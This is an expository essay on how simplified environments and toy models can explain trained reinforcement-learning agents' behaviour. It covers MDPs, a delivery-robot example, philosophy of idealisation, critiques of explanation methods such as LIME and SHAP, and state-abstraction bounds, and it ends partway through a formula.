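# Simplified environments and toy models as explanations of how trained agents behave

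## Agents, environments and what a simplified one is meant to explain

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by acting and receiving a numerical score for the results. Such systems play games, steer robots and do office work on computers. To find out why one behaves as it does, researchers often study it, or a smaller system in its place, in an environment much simpler than the one it normally works in. For example, a grid of twenty-five squares may stand in for a building, or a dozen invented emails for all of a company's correspondence.

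An agent is a trained system that receives observations and chooses actions. Its environment is everything that turns those actions into its next observations and rewards, where a reward is a number that scores what has just happened. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines agents slightly more narrowly, as systems that must also adapt their behaviour to feedback. The wider definition includes agents that have stopped learning, the kind people most often want explained.

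An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes. The policy is usually encoded in the weights of a neural network, the numbers that determine what the network computes. Training adjusts these weights to make actions that lead to high reward more likely. A language-model agent also has a harness, van Duijn and colleagues' term for the ordinary code that builds the model's prompts, runs its tools and stores what has happened so far. The harness is part of the agent, so replacing it with a simpler one changes the agent even if every weight stays the same.

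### The Markov decision process

Suppose a delivery robot carries parcels from a warehouse's mailroom to the front desk, a job it learned in a computer simulation of the building. It can cross a loading bay, which takes 10 steps, or go around the storage hall, which takes 25. The robot always takes the longer route.

The standard formal description of such a problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP, which has five parts:

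- S, the set of states, meaning every situation the environment can be in: where the robot is, whether it holds a parcel, where the forklifts are.
- A, the set of actions: a step in one of four directions, or putting the parcel down.
- P(s′ | s, a), the transition probabilities: the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′.
- R(s, a), the reward: for the robot, 1 when the parcel arrives and 0 otherwise.
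- γ, the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one.

*A Model-Driven Approach for Developing Families of Reinforcement Learning Environments* (2026) describes the process as a loop. At time t, the agent observes the state sₜ, selects an action aₜ according to its policy π(a | s), receives the reward rₜ = R(sₜ, aₜ) and moves to the state sₜ₊₁. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ⋯.

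With γ = 0.99, a delivery 10 steps away is worth 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904, and a delivery 25 steps away is worth about 0.778, so the short way is better if both routes always succeed. But if a forklift sometimes drives into the loading bay behind the robot and traps it there, the parcel never arrives. If this happens in more than about 14% of runs, the long way is better, because 0.86 × 0.904 is about 0.778. Behaviour that looks like a mistake to an observer may therefore be optimal in the MDP that the agent trained on.

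Luo, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Digital Agents*, split the MDP into the environment (states, actions and transitions) and the task (reward, discount factor, starting states and stopping rule). The same warehouse could be used for deliveries or a night patrol. A researcher can therefore simplify either part and keep the other, for example by shrinking the warehouse without changing the goal. Luo and colleagues also warn that the MDP is a convenient abstraction. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and many environments that involve language, memory or tools break that assumption. The agent also often sees only part of the state, as when a forklift is round a corner, and a good policy then has to use past observations.

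### Why a complete description seldom explains

Someone could answer the question about the robot by printing every weight in its network and the action it would take in each possible state, but this would explain very little. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, observe that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that its makers can inspect all of its millions of weights yet cannot say how it tells a cat from a dog. They attribute this to limited compressibility. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but three rules are enough for unbeatable play. Go has no known short set of rules for playing well, and any handful of rules leaves out most of the skill. They advise studying the architecture, learning rule and objective, which people do understand, before studying the trained network.

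Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, agree with much of this account of the problem. They think the obstacle is complexity rather than opacity, since researchers can record every weight and gradient. They are more hopeful about the solution, which is a theory at the right level of detail. A map as detailed as the world would be as big as the world and of little use. The philosopher Elgin goes further in *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods*, arguing that some details should be left out because too much information hides the patterns on which understanding depends.

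The argument from compressibility is a good one against any short account of a whole policy, but it is weaker against a short account of one regularity within it. The robot's complete policy, including how it opens doors and swerves round pallets, may have no compact description, even though its habit of taking the long way round has a simple explanation. A small environment therefore only has to contain what bears on that one behaviour. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes this idea, listing "human-readable MDPs" among the ways to explain a policy. Some methods of this kind transform the original MDP to make it interpretable.

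### Four questions inside "why does it do that?"

Suppose the following is true of the robot. In the simulation, a forklift trapped it in a fifth of its runs through the loading bay, and the robot could not tell beforehand which runs those would be. A yellow stripe on the floor marked the entrance to the bay, and the trained policy turns away whenever the camera picks up a yellow stripe. A few units in the network respond to yellow stripes and lower the probability of going straight on. In a second warehouse, where yellow stripes mark ordinary walkways, the robot repeatedly makes unnecessary detours.

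Each of these facts is a reasonable answer to "why does it do that?", and none can replace another. Biologists met the same difficulty long ago, and the biologist Niko Tinbergen's four questions separate a behaviour's mechanism, development, function and evolution. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's web page *Concept 1* adapts these questions to the study of machine behaviour. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) instead uses the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels, which it illustrates with a cash register. The register adds numbers (the computation), works digit by digit with carrying (the algorithm), and does this physically with gears or chips (the implementation). *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) sorts explanations of agents by whether they concern the features behind a single action,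 the training process and the MDP, or the policy's long-run behaviour. For work with simplified environments, it is more practical to divide the question by the kind of experiment that could answer it.

In a fixed-agent test, the researcher changes the environment but not the trained agent, to find out which features of the situation the policy responds to. For example, the researcher could put the robot in a bare replica with two corridors and paint out the stripe. If the robot now goes straight on, the stripe is a difference-maker, a factor whose change would change the behaviour. Removing the forklifts but leaving the stripe has no effect. Researchers can also intervene on the agent's side of the loop. In *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025) add random disturbances to a policy's actions, record what happens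 to the total reward, and fit a small causal model that responds to interventions roughly as the original system does. They used this method to find biases and failure modes in policies for pendulum control and robot table tennis.

Explaining why training produced this policy and not another requires a retraining test, in which the researcher changes the environment and trains the agent again in it. With no forklifts in the simulation, the short way always succeeds, and a new robot should learn to take it. Forklifts therefore greatly affect which policy training produces, even though they make no difference to the existing robot. An investigator who ran only the fixed-agent test would wrongly rule them out as a cause.

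A simplified agent can help explain what computation inside an agent produces its behaviour. The robot's network may be too big to analyse in full, but a researcher can train a network with a few dozen weights on a five-by-five grid with one striped square, and work out what every weight does. The finding is established only for the small network until someone shows that the large one works in the same way.

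To test whether the robot would do the same elsewhere, researchers can vary the test scenario, building many small warehouses that differ in the colour of the stripe, the traffic and the length of the detour, and count how often the robot takes the detour in each. For a language-model agent, the scenarios are mostly text and vary in what the instructions say, who sends them and what is at stake.

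### Shortcuts and unfamiliar situations

Researchers call the yellow stripe a shortcut, meaning a cue that predicts the right action in training without being what the task is about. The term has nothing to do with the shorter route. In the simulation, the stripe marked only the loading bay, so a policy that turned away from yellow stripes earned as much reward as one that recognised and avoided the loading bay. The difference shows only off-distribution, in situations such as the second warehouse that are unlike those the agent met in training.

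*Breaking Habits* (2025) uses two mazes to isolate the effect. In one, the agent sees a green or purple signal at the start that tells it which goal to head for, then sees only its own location. It can remember the signal, but no longer needs to once it has learned a separate path to each goal, because its location shows which goal it is heading for. The maze also has ice, on which the agent can slip between the upper and lower cells, and after a slip its location no longer reliably indicates its goal. In the other maze, the best route never enters the bottom row, so a trained agent can ignore the last element of its observations. The experimenters then add a diversion sign in the middle of the maze, which forces the agent into the bottom row, where the ignored element matters. The diversion is a fixed-agent test in a purpose-built off-distribution situation.

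A simplified environment may itself be off-distribution, which makes it harder to tell why an agent behaves as it does there. If the robot turns in circles in the bare replica, the cause could be the missing stripe or the blank white walls, which never appeared in training.

### Leaving out and distorting

Philosophers of science distinguish two kinds of simplification, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* calls Aristotelian and Galilean idealisation. Aristotelian idealisation leaves out properties that do not matter to the problem, as in a model of the planets that gives only their positions over time. Galilean idealisation deliberately introduces something false, such as a frictionless ice rink. Many models do both; the planetary model also treats planets as perfect spheres. Some philosophers hold that pure omission never states a falsehood, while others argue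 that leaving out a factor with a causal role already misdescribes the system.

A plan of the robot's warehouse omits detail if it leaves out the colour of the shelves, and distorts the warehouse if the robot jumps from square to square and the forklifts never move. This distinction is harder to draw when the environment has to run. The robot's network takes a camera image as input, so the simulation has to supply one, and the shelves in it must have some colour. A researcher who makes them grey has replaced their colour rather than omitted it, and the policy may react to the change. In a fixed-agent test, then, much of what looks like omission is distortion, and it needs to meet whatever standard one sets for acceptable distortion.

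### The term "toy model"

A toy model is a deliberately small system that researchers study to learn about a larger one. In research on agents, the environment, the agent, or both may be small. Liu (2026), in *When I say "toy models", what do I mean?*, traces the term to physics, where the usual example is the Ising model of a magnet. This model reduces each atom to a point on a lattice that has two possible states and interacts only with its neighbours, yet it reproduces the sudden loss of magnetisation above a critical temperature. Albantakis (2025), in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, calls the Ising model "embedded" because it belongs to an established theory, and contrasts it with "autonomous" toy models, such as the predator-prey equations in ecology, which presuppose no general theory. Toy environments for agents are mostly autonomous, because there is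 no theory to embed them in.

Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann (2016), in *Understanding (With) Toy Models*, argue that the purpose of such models is to give individual scientists understanding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, toy models are usually not good at prediction. *Talk about toy models* goes further and holds that a toy model can serve important purposes without representing anything. That may be right for some models in statistical mechanics, but it doesn't help much with the robot, because a claim about why the robot makes its detour has to be about the robot.

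Neuroscience has its own tradition of using small models. The Transmitter's *Not playing around*, an essay in favour of them, traces the tradition back to 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts used circuits with one to three hidden neurons to show how nerve cells could carry out logical operations. Its more recent examples include work at the AI company Anthropic, where researchers used networks of 2 to 40 neurons to study when a single neuron comes to respond to several unrelated inputs. The essay also describes how researchers used a network with one hidden neuron to show that silencing one element at a time gives a false picture of how a network works. They devised a way of silencing combinations of elements instead, and later applied it to a model with 56 billion parameters.

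In reinforcement learning, "toy" has often meant a simple test of an algorithm. Luo and colleagues describe GridWorld (movement on a grid) and CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart) as early "toy problems" for checking that learning algorithms converge in practice as theory predicts. Curriculum learning also uses small environments, training an agent on simple settings before harder ones. Neither use explains anything about a particular agent, so being small is not enough to make an environment an explanation.

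Liu adds that in AI, the network and its data can each be simple or complex, and any combination counts as a toy unless both are complex. If "environment" replaces "data", a fixed-agent test puts the full agent in a simple environment, while a stand-in agent on a grid is a simple agent in a simple environment. Liu also addresses the common objection that a toy and a real system may behave alike for entirely different reasons. One student had reproduced an odd behaviour of an image-generating model using a small network and two-dimensional data, but it was unclear whether the mechanism was the same, and the toy's metric did not transfer to the real model. Liu suggests moving between the toy and the real system one feature at a time, for instance by keeping the full-size network and cutting the image collection to ten pictures, one for each class.

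## Deciding what an explanation may leave out or distort

A simplified environment nearly always distorts something, so a researcher needs a standard for telling harmless distortions from misleading ones. Philosophers of science have proposed several, mostly with physics and the social sciences in mind.

### Distorting only what makes no difference

The philosopher Michael Strevens has the simplest proposal, that an idealisation is harmless if it distorts only factors that make no difference to what one wants to explain. One finds those factors by taking a full causal account of an event and removing its parts one by one, leaving a part out for good whenever the rest still entails that the event happens. The parts that have to stay are the difference-makers. A model may omit everything else, or give it an obviously false value. Reutlinger and colleagues note that on this account even the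 false assumptions carry true information about which factors are irrelevant.

The standard example is the ideal gas law, PV = NkT, which relates the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of a gas of N particles (k is a constant of nature). The usual derivation assumes that the particles never interact, though in every real gas they do. Sullivan and Khalifa (2019), in *Idealizations and Understanding*, start from the partition function, Z = Σ e^(−E/kT), summed over every state the gas can be in, where E is the state's energy. If the particles don't interact, each can be anywhere in the volume wherever the others are, so Z = Vᴺ f(T)ᴺ for some function f of temperature alone. Pressure is kT times the rate at which ln Z grows with V. That rate is N/V, so PV = NkT.

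Physicists can also do the derivation without the false assumption. The result is the virial equation:

PV/NkT = 1 + B/V + C/V² + D/V³ + ⋯

B accounts for forces between pairs of molecules, C for triplets, and so on. As the pressure falls, the gas fills a larger volume, so B/V shrinks and C/V² shrinks faster. For one mole of carbon dioxide at room temperature, B is about −120 cm³ and C about 5,000 cm⁶. At atmospheric pressure the gas fills about 24,000 cm³, which makes B/V −0.005 and C/V² about 0.00001, so the ideal law is wrong by half a per cent. In a container of 240 cm³, B/V is −0.5 and C/V² is about 0.09, and the true pressure is only about 60% of what the ideal law predicts. Physicists then need a law that includes the forces between molecules, such as van der Waals's equation.

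Which factors count as difference-makers also depends on the question. The ideal gas model assumes that particles never attract one another, and such particles can't condense. The model therefore can't help explain why steam turns into water, even if it predicts the steam's pressure well.

*SIDEs* (Sullivan 2024) contrasts the gas law with a model that the Dutch health institute RIVM built in 2021 to trace nitrogen pollution. To save computing time, the model let nitrogen from roads spread only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms travelled much farther. This overstated farms' share of the pollution, and the modellers later removed the cut-off. Suppose that roads and farms each emit 100 tonnes, and that 40 tonnes from each source land more than 5 km away. The model counts 60 tonnes from roads and 100 from farms, so farms appear to cause 62.5% of the pollution instead of half. Applying the cut-off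 to both sources would have made the total too low but left the shares correct. That error would matter to someone estimating total nitrogen, but not to someone comparing the two sources.

Strevens's standard is a good definition of a harmless distortion but is less useful for identifying one. Physicists can calculate how much the ideal gas law leaves out because they have a theory that supplies the missing terms. Researchers who simplify a trained agent's environment usually have no such theory, and often simplify it to find out which features make a difference. They therefore have to test by experiment whether a distortion is harmless.

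### Minimal models

Water, air and oil flow through a pipe in much the same pattern, although their molecules differ greatly. A computer model called a lattice gas produces the same pattern, although no real fluid works the way it does. Its identical particles hop between the points of a grid, all at the same speed, and change direction by fixed rules when they meet.

Batterman and Rice (2014), in *Minimal Model Explanations*, argue that a minimal model can explain how real systems behave. They attribute its explanatory power to an account of why a whole class of systems behaves alike on a large scale, namely that the details distinguishing them are irrelevant, rather than to features the model shares with those systems. Physicists call this a universality class, which *Modeling Multiscale Patterns* defines as a set of systems that behave similarly despite perhaps drastic physical differences.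 In the best-understood cases, physicists establish the class with the renormalisation group, a mathematical procedure that repeatedly averages over small-scale detail and tracks what remains. For example, it explains why certain magnets and fluids follow the same power laws near their critical points. Once physicists know that a system belongs to a class, they can study the simplest member in its place.

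In 2015, the philosopher Marc Lange objected that if the lattice gas explains the flow of water because both belong to the same class, then water should equally explain the behaviour of the lattice gas, and it doesn't seem to. Lange also argued that the account threatens to collapse into the view it opposes. Any argument that molecular details are irrelevant relies on features that water and the lattice gas share, such as particles affecting only their neighbours and collisions conserving momentum, so the shared features seem to provide the explanation after all. Rodriguez (2021), who assesses Batterman's version of the argument for critical points, also doubts that the distortions make such models explanatory, and attributes their success to a particular combination of physical and formal analogies.

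A defender can answer the point about direction by saying that a minimal model is meant to explain why a pattern recurs across many systems, not why one particular system shows it. This is reasonable, but it limits what a minimal model can do for research on agents. Such a model might explain why robots trained in very different buildings all learn to make detours, but not why one robot makes its detour, which is what its owner usually wants to know. The researcher also has to show that there is a class of systems that share the pattern, and how far that class extends. Finding the same habit on ten different grids suggests that such a class exists, but not that it includes a robot with a camera in a building full of forklifts.

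### How something could happen and how it does

The economist Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation has become the favourite test case for these debates. Agents of two colours start at random positions on a grid with some empty squares. An agent moves to a nearby empty square if fewer than about 30% of its neighbours share its colour. An agent with eight neighbours therefore stays if three of them match it, even though most of its neighbours are the other colour. But when an agent leaves, nearby agents of its colour lose a matching neighbour, and some of them fall below 30% and leave too. After a few rounds, the grid has separated into blocks of one colour.

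The model does not accurately describe any real city. Its agents know the colour of everyone around them, can always afford to move, and have no income or education. Real cities also did not start from a random arrangement. Sullivan and Khalifa mention Baltimore, where explicit laws once prohibited integration.

Reutlinger and colleagues consider three ways to read Schelling's model as a true account of how segregation came about, and find that none clearly works. Strevens's reading requires that income and the cost of moving made no difference to segregation, which nobody has shown. The second option is de-idealisation, or replacing the false assumptions with more accurate ones. A well-confirmed theory can guide this work, as Newton's mechanics does when an astronomer starts with the Sun and one planet and then adds the others, but Schelling's model belongs to no such theory. On the third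 reading, the model describes how people would tend to behave if no other causes interfered. That may be true, but explaining actual segregation also requires knowing what happens when other causes do interfere, and there are no general laws for combining them.

They conclude that the model gives a how-possibly explanation, which identifies factors that could produce the phenomenon, whereas a how-actually explanation identifies the factors that did. A how-possibly explanation is still useful. Schelling needed only one possible mechanism to refute the claim that segregation can arise only from openly racist attitudes. How-possibly models can also lead to better ones. In a model of incomes that Reutlinger and colleagues discuss, pairs of agents pool all their money and divide it at random. A later version, which let agents keep some savings out of each exchange, fitted real income data more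 closely.

Ylikoski and Aydinonat, in *Understanding with Theoretical Models*, place Schelling's model in a cluster of related models that together offer a menu of possible explanations. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, gives toy models in general a similar role, which is to show the least a system needs for some property to appear. *Is credibility a guide to possibility?* challenges even the claim that such models show what is possible, noting that they exclude factors known to affect real populations and that their idealisations are hard to remove by the usual methods.

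The same distinction applies to a simplified environment. If a small network on a grid learned to avoid yellow squares because its runs tended to fail there, this would show that an agent can learn a detour without representing forklifts, but not that the warehouse robot learned its detour that way. Hangleiter, Carolan and Thébault (2021), in *Analogue Quantum Simulation*, warn physicists about a similar confusion. Physicists can use a single laboratory experiment to learn about a mathematical model or a concrete physical system, often both at once, but the two goals require different checks.

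### Whether the falsehoods explain anything

Some falsehoods may be acceptable in an explanation, but Sullivan and Khalifa argue that no one has yet produced a case in which the falsehoods themselves contribute to understanding.

Their argument has three steps. They first "downplay" the idealisation by showing that it only makes calculation easier or a pattern more noticeable. They then de-idealise it, showing that a more accurate model yields the same insight with more work. For the gas, the virial equation also shows that the forces between molecules hardly matter at low density. Finally, they "demythologise" the idealisation by pointing out that it was reliable only because it agreed with the accurate version. If the extra terms in the virial equation had not vanished, assuming non-interacting particles would have wrongly implied that the forces were irrelevant.

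The more accurate versions of Schelling's model use survey data on real people's preferences, and some include age, income, education and racial prejudice. They confirm that a preference for similar neighbours contributes to segregation. If they had shown that racist institutions or prejudice caused all of it, Schelling's model would still have run the same way, but it would not have identified an actual cause of segregation.

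Sullivan and Khalifa argue that making a pattern noticeable is not in itself a contribution to understanding, because errors and prejudices can be just as noticeable as truths. They imagine people who can grasp that Einstein's IQ is irrelevant to the behaviour of gases only by pretending that the particles are a community that has banished him. The fiction helps these people, but it would be odd to count it as a source of knowledge about gases.

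The philosopher Alisa Bokulich offers a harder case from quantum physics. A quantum particle moving in a stadium-shaped region can be especially likely to be found along paths that a classical ball would retrace forever. Quantum particles have no such paths, but physicists use them to explain this pattern. Bokulich holds that this gives better understanding than solving the quantum equations numerically. Sullivan and Khalifa respond that she never names a question that can be answered only by using the fictional paths. They suspect that people confuse understanding a model, which is easier when the model is simple, with understanding the thing it models.

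Convenience may be more than a minor reason to simplify a model. Reutlinger and colleagues describe a realistic model of youth unemployment in Stockholm, built on demographic data with 87,924 agents, and doubt that any researcher could grasp it as a whole. An accurate model that nobody can follow is little use as an explanation, even if it contains everything an explanation needs.

Still, Sullivan and Khalifa are right about where the justification comes from. A simplified environment supports a claim about an agent only to the extent that the claim would also hold in a less simplified one. Researchers on agents can check this more easily than Schelling could. He couldn't rerun the history of Baltimore without its segregation laws, but the robot's makers can put the forklifts back into a small simulation, or take them out of the large one, and retrain it.

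### Explanations of machine-learning models

The same dispute has arisen over software that explains the decisions of machine-learning models. To explain one decision, such as the rejection of a loan application, a widely used method called LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the application. It records what the model decides about each copy and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, giving the copies most similar to the original the most influence. The weights indicate which features mattered, such as high debt counting most against the applicant. Another method, SHAP, uses a formula from game theory to divide responsibility for the decision among the features.

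The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that explanations of this kind "must be wrong". If a simple explanation matched the original model perfectly, it could replace the model. If the model is still needed, the explanation must differ from it somewhere, and the person affected by a decision can't tell where. Rudin concluded that high-stakes decisions should rely on models simple enough for people to understand directly.

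The philosopher Will Fleisher replied that this objection would also rule out much of science. The ideal gas law describes a mechanism that no gas has and gives slightly wrong answers, yet people learn from it. Fleisher argues that LIME simplifies in the same way as scientific models do. It gives people something they can follow, marks some features as irrelevant by setting their influence to zero, and concentrates on one causal pattern among many. Concentrating on one pattern can mean ignoring real difference-makers, which Strevens does not allow. Biologists do this when they use a model with an infinite population that reproduces asexually to explain why vampire bats share food. Population size and sexual reproduction do affect how traits spread, but including them would obscure the benefit of returning favours.

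Fleisher's reply defeats the claim that a false explanation can't give understanding. It leaves open whether any particular method gives it. Sullivan makes this criticism, saying that Fleisher compares the methods' aims with those of science and stops short of checking whether they achieve them. Her own framework, SIDEs (short for "Separating Idealization from Deceptive 'Explanations'"), is meant for that check. It has five features:

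- Purpose: what the simplification is for, such as understanding a decision or telling an applicant how to reverse it.
- Idealisation practice: the methods of simplifying, together with a justification for using them.
- Ideals: the values behind the practice. For Strevens's approach, which Sullivan uses as her working example, these are simplicity and the isolation of difference-makers.
- Rules: tests that turn the ideals into something a researcher can measure.
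- User-facing explanation: the form in which the result reaches the people who rely on it.

An idealisation succeeds if it meets the standard for each of the five features and the features fit together. Sullivan finds that the leading methods often fall short, starting with the standard for purpose. LIME's inventors said they aimed to establish users' trust. But trust doesn't always depend on understanding the reasons for a decision, as when a patient trusts a doctor's diagnosis. An explanation suited to trust that depends on such understanding may not suit trust that doesn't, and vice versa.

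The rules cause more trouble. Sullivan proposes three possible ones, where b is the original model and e the explanation:

- Map: b(x) = e(x) for every input x, so that the explanation always gives the same answer as the model.
- Elimination: b(X − Y) = b(X), where X is the full set of input features and Y is any selection of those that the explanation marks as irrelevant. Removing them must leave the decision unchanged.
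- Prob: one of the other rules holds with a probability above some threshold t.

In one comparison of such methods, the best agreed with the original model only about 85% of the time, and LIME often did worse, so these methods fail the map rule. Sullivan knew of no experiment that tests elimination directly, but other researchers had built models whose most important feature neither LIME nor SHAP revealed, which suggests that the methods would not reliably pass such a test. The probabilistic rule is easier to satisfy, but a person who was denied a loan wants the actual reason, which may not be the most probable one.

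A strict reading of the map rule is too demanding, because the ideal gas law would fail it too. The important difference is that physicists know where the law's errors lie and how fast they grow, whereas a figure of 85% agreement doesn't show which decisions make up the other 15%.

A counterfactual explanation identifies the smallest change to an application that would have reversed the decision. It can give an applicant practical advice, such as paying off some debt. But applicants can't change their race, so if race mattered most to the decision, practical advice can't mention it and may conceal the real reason. Sullivan accepts this omission as long as the applicant doesn't mistake the advice for an account of how the model works.

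She suggests using several imperfect methods together, as chemists use two incompatible models of the chemical bond. This would make deception harder, since attacks designed to fool LIME didn't work on SHAP. But the methods can disagree, and then someone needs a rule for weighing them. A researcher who studied one agent in several small environments and got conflicting results would also need such a rule.

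### Seven squares in place of a warehouse

Sullivan's five features also apply to simplified environments. For example, the delivery robot chooses between 10 steps through the loading bay, with a 20% risk of a trap, and 25 steps around the storage hall. A simplified version could replace the warehouse with a ring of seven squares, where the front desk is two steps from the start in one direction and five in the other. The only square between them on the short side stands for the loading bay, and a run that enters it has a 20% chance of ending there without reward. The ring leaves out the forklifts, shelves, camera images and yellow stripe.

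The toy model is meant to explain why training produced a robot that takes the long way. It is built using Strevens's practice of including few features, and only those that affect which route training favours. The rest can be left out because the expected reward for each route depends only on the route's length, the chance of a trap and the discount factor.

The map rule requires the better route to be the same in the ring as in the warehouse. With the original discount factor of 0.99, the short way round the ring is worth 0.8 × 0.99², about 0.784, and the long way 0.99⁵, about 0.951. In the warehouse, the figures are 0.723 and 0.778, so the long way is better in both. But if the chance of a trap falls to 10%, the short way becomes better in the warehouse, at 0.814 against 0.778, while the long way is still better in the ring, at 0.951 against 0.882. The ring has the same kind of fault as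 the nitrogen model. Shrinking the building took 8 steps off the short route and 20 off the long one, so the ring understates how much value the detour loses to discounting.

An easy repair is to lower the discount factor in the ring to 0.99⁵, or about 0.951, so that each step counts as five. The two routes then have exactly the same values as in the warehouse, whatever the chance of a trap. The distances and the discount factor are both false, but their effects cancel out.

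These sums show which route is best, but training doesn't always find it. To apply the elimination rule, the researcher would remove from the full simulation everything the ring lacks, keep the 20% risk, and train new robots to see whether they still take the long way. The researcher would need to remove features together as well as one at a time. If a stripe and a warning lamp both mark the loading bay, a robot can learn to avoid the bay using either, and only removing both would show that it needs some kind of marker. Because training involves chance, a probabilistic rule makes sense here, such as requiring at least nine out of ten new robots to take the same route.

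The user-facing explanation needs to make clear that the ring explains only what training rewarded. Otherwise, a warehouse manager who reads that the robot avoids the loading bay because forklifts trap it there might reasonably ban forklifts from the bay and expect faster deliveries. But the existing robot responds to the yellow stripe, which the ring doesn't contain.

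## Checking whether a smaller environment is equivalent for the agent

Adjusting the discount factor was enough to make the ring of seven squares match the warehouse. Computer scientists have found more general conditions under which a small environment can replace a large one. They mostly wanted to solve large problems with less computation, so most of these conditions guarantee that the best policy for the small environment is also best, or nearly best, for the large one. To explain a trained agent, we instead need a guarantee that the agent would behave the same way in both environments, whatever its policy is.

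### Merging states

For example, an agent might move along a corridor of four cells. A goal is visible at the left or right end, and a lamp on the wall is red or blue. Neither changes during a run. The agent can step left or right, and a step into a wall leaves it where it is. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and ends the run. With four positions, two goal sides and two lamp colours, the corridor has 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 states.

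A state abstraction is a function φ that assigns each state s of the full MDP to a state φ(s) of a smaller one. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2016), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, build the smaller MDP by averaging. Each original state gets a weight ω(s), and the weights within a merged group add up to 1. The rewards and transition probabilities are then:

- R′(x, a) = Σ ω(s) R(s, a), summed over the states s with φ(s) = x.
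- P′(y | x, a) = Σ ω(s) P(s′ | s, a), summed over the states s with φ(s) = x and s′ with φ(s′) = y.

A policy π′ for the small MDP can also be used in the large one, by taking action π′(φ(s)) in state s. But the definition also allows useless abstractions. For example, merging all 16 corridor states into one would satisfy it, and the resulting policy couldn't depend on where the goal is.

Bisimulation is a much stricter condition. It lets two states s₁ and s₂ share a group only if, for every action a and every group C:

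- R(s₁, a) = R(s₂, a).
- Σ P(s′ | s₁, a) = Σ P(s′ | s₂, a), with both sums over the states s′ in C.

For two states to be merged, every action must earn the same reward in both and have the same chance of leading to each group of merged states. The lamp affects neither movement nor reward, so corridor states that differ only in the lamp's colour meet both conditions. For instance, when the goal is on the left, stepping left from the second cell earns 1 whether the lamp is red or blue. Merging each such pair leaves 8 states, and the best policy is still to walk towards the goal.

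An MDP homomorphism can relabel actions as well as merge states. Ravindran and Barto, in *Approximate Homomorphisms*, define it as a function f on states together with a function g_s for each state s, which translates the actions available there. The two must satisfy:

- P′(f(s′) | f(s), g_s(a)) = Σ P(s″ | s, a), summed over the states s″ with f(s″) = f(s′).
- R′(f(s), g_s(a)) = R(s, a).

These are the conditions for bisimulation, except that an action in one state may correspond to a different action in another. Ravindran and Barto's example is a grid that is symmetrical about a diagonal, where going east from one cell is equivalent to going north from its mirror image. In the corridor, f can keep only the distance to the goal, while g_s turns "left" and "right" into "towards" and "away", which leaves 4 states. An optimal policy for these states, translated back through f and g_s, is optimal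 in the full corridor.

*Homomorphic Mappings for Value-Preserving State Aggregation in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) uses "homomorphic" differently, applying it to two Markov chains whose value functions have a linear relationship. The ring of seven squares preserves the values of two whole routes but not what happens at each step, since one step in the ring stands for five in the warehouse. It therefore isn't a homomorphic image of the warehouse in Ravindran and Barto's sense.

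### When states are only nearly alike

Exact matches are rare. The corridor's two halves, for example, are no longer mirror images if steps to the right succeed 90% of the time and steps to the left only 80%. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that finding exact matches often requires solving the full problem first, which leaves little reason to shrink it.

Abel and colleagues therefore allow near matches. Let Q*(s, a) be the optimal action value, the expected discounted reward for taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. Two states may share a group if |Q*(s₁, a) − Q*(s₂, a)| ≤ ε for every action a. If all groups meet this condition, the best policy for the small MDP loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ)² in value when used in the full MDP, from any starting state.

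The proof has three steps, shown here with ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9:

1. Averaging over a group introduces an error of at most ε at each step. Discounted and added up, ε + γε + γ²ε + ⋯ comes to ε/(1 − γ), or 0.1, so the small MDP's action values are wrong by at most that much.
2. The best action may look 0.1 worse than it is and another action 0.1 better. Choosing the wrong one therefore costs at most 2ε/(1 − γ), or 0.2.
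3. The agent may make such a mistake at every step. Adding up the discounted costs divides by 1 − γ once more, which gives 2ε/(1 − γ)², or 2.

The result assumes rewards between 0 and 1, so with γ = 0.9 no policy can be worth more than 1/(1 − γ) = 10. With a bound of 2, the agent could lose up to a fifth of that maximum, even though the merged states differed by only 0.01.

The guarantee weakens quickly as γ approaches 1. At the delivery robot's discount factor of 0.99, the same ε gives a bound of 200, twice the greatest value possible with rewards of at most 1 per step. The robot receives only one reward of 1 per run, so the bound is useless unless ε is below 0.00005. Researchers seldom know the optimal action values, so they would more often compare rewards and transition probabilities. If those differ by at most ε, the bound is 2ε(1 + γ(|S| − 1))/(1 − γ)³, where |S| is the number of states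 in the full MDP. For the 16-state corridor, with ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, this comes to 290.

Actual losses can be far smaller than the bound. In an extended version of their paper, Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017) solved several small problems, merged states with similar action values, and measured how well the resulting policies did. In a taxi problem, where the agent picks up passengers and takes them to their destinations, merging caused no loss with γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.02, although the bound on the loss was 16 out of a possible 20. With slightly larger values of ε, performance fell sharply. They attribute this to the task having a goal, since the agent earns no reward once merging removes information needed to reach it. In a problem with 100 randomly connected states, performance declined gradually, because many policies were nearly as good as the best one.

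Ravindran and Barto have a bound of their own for approximate homomorphisms:

2/(1 − γ) × (K_r + γδK_p / (2(1 − γ)))

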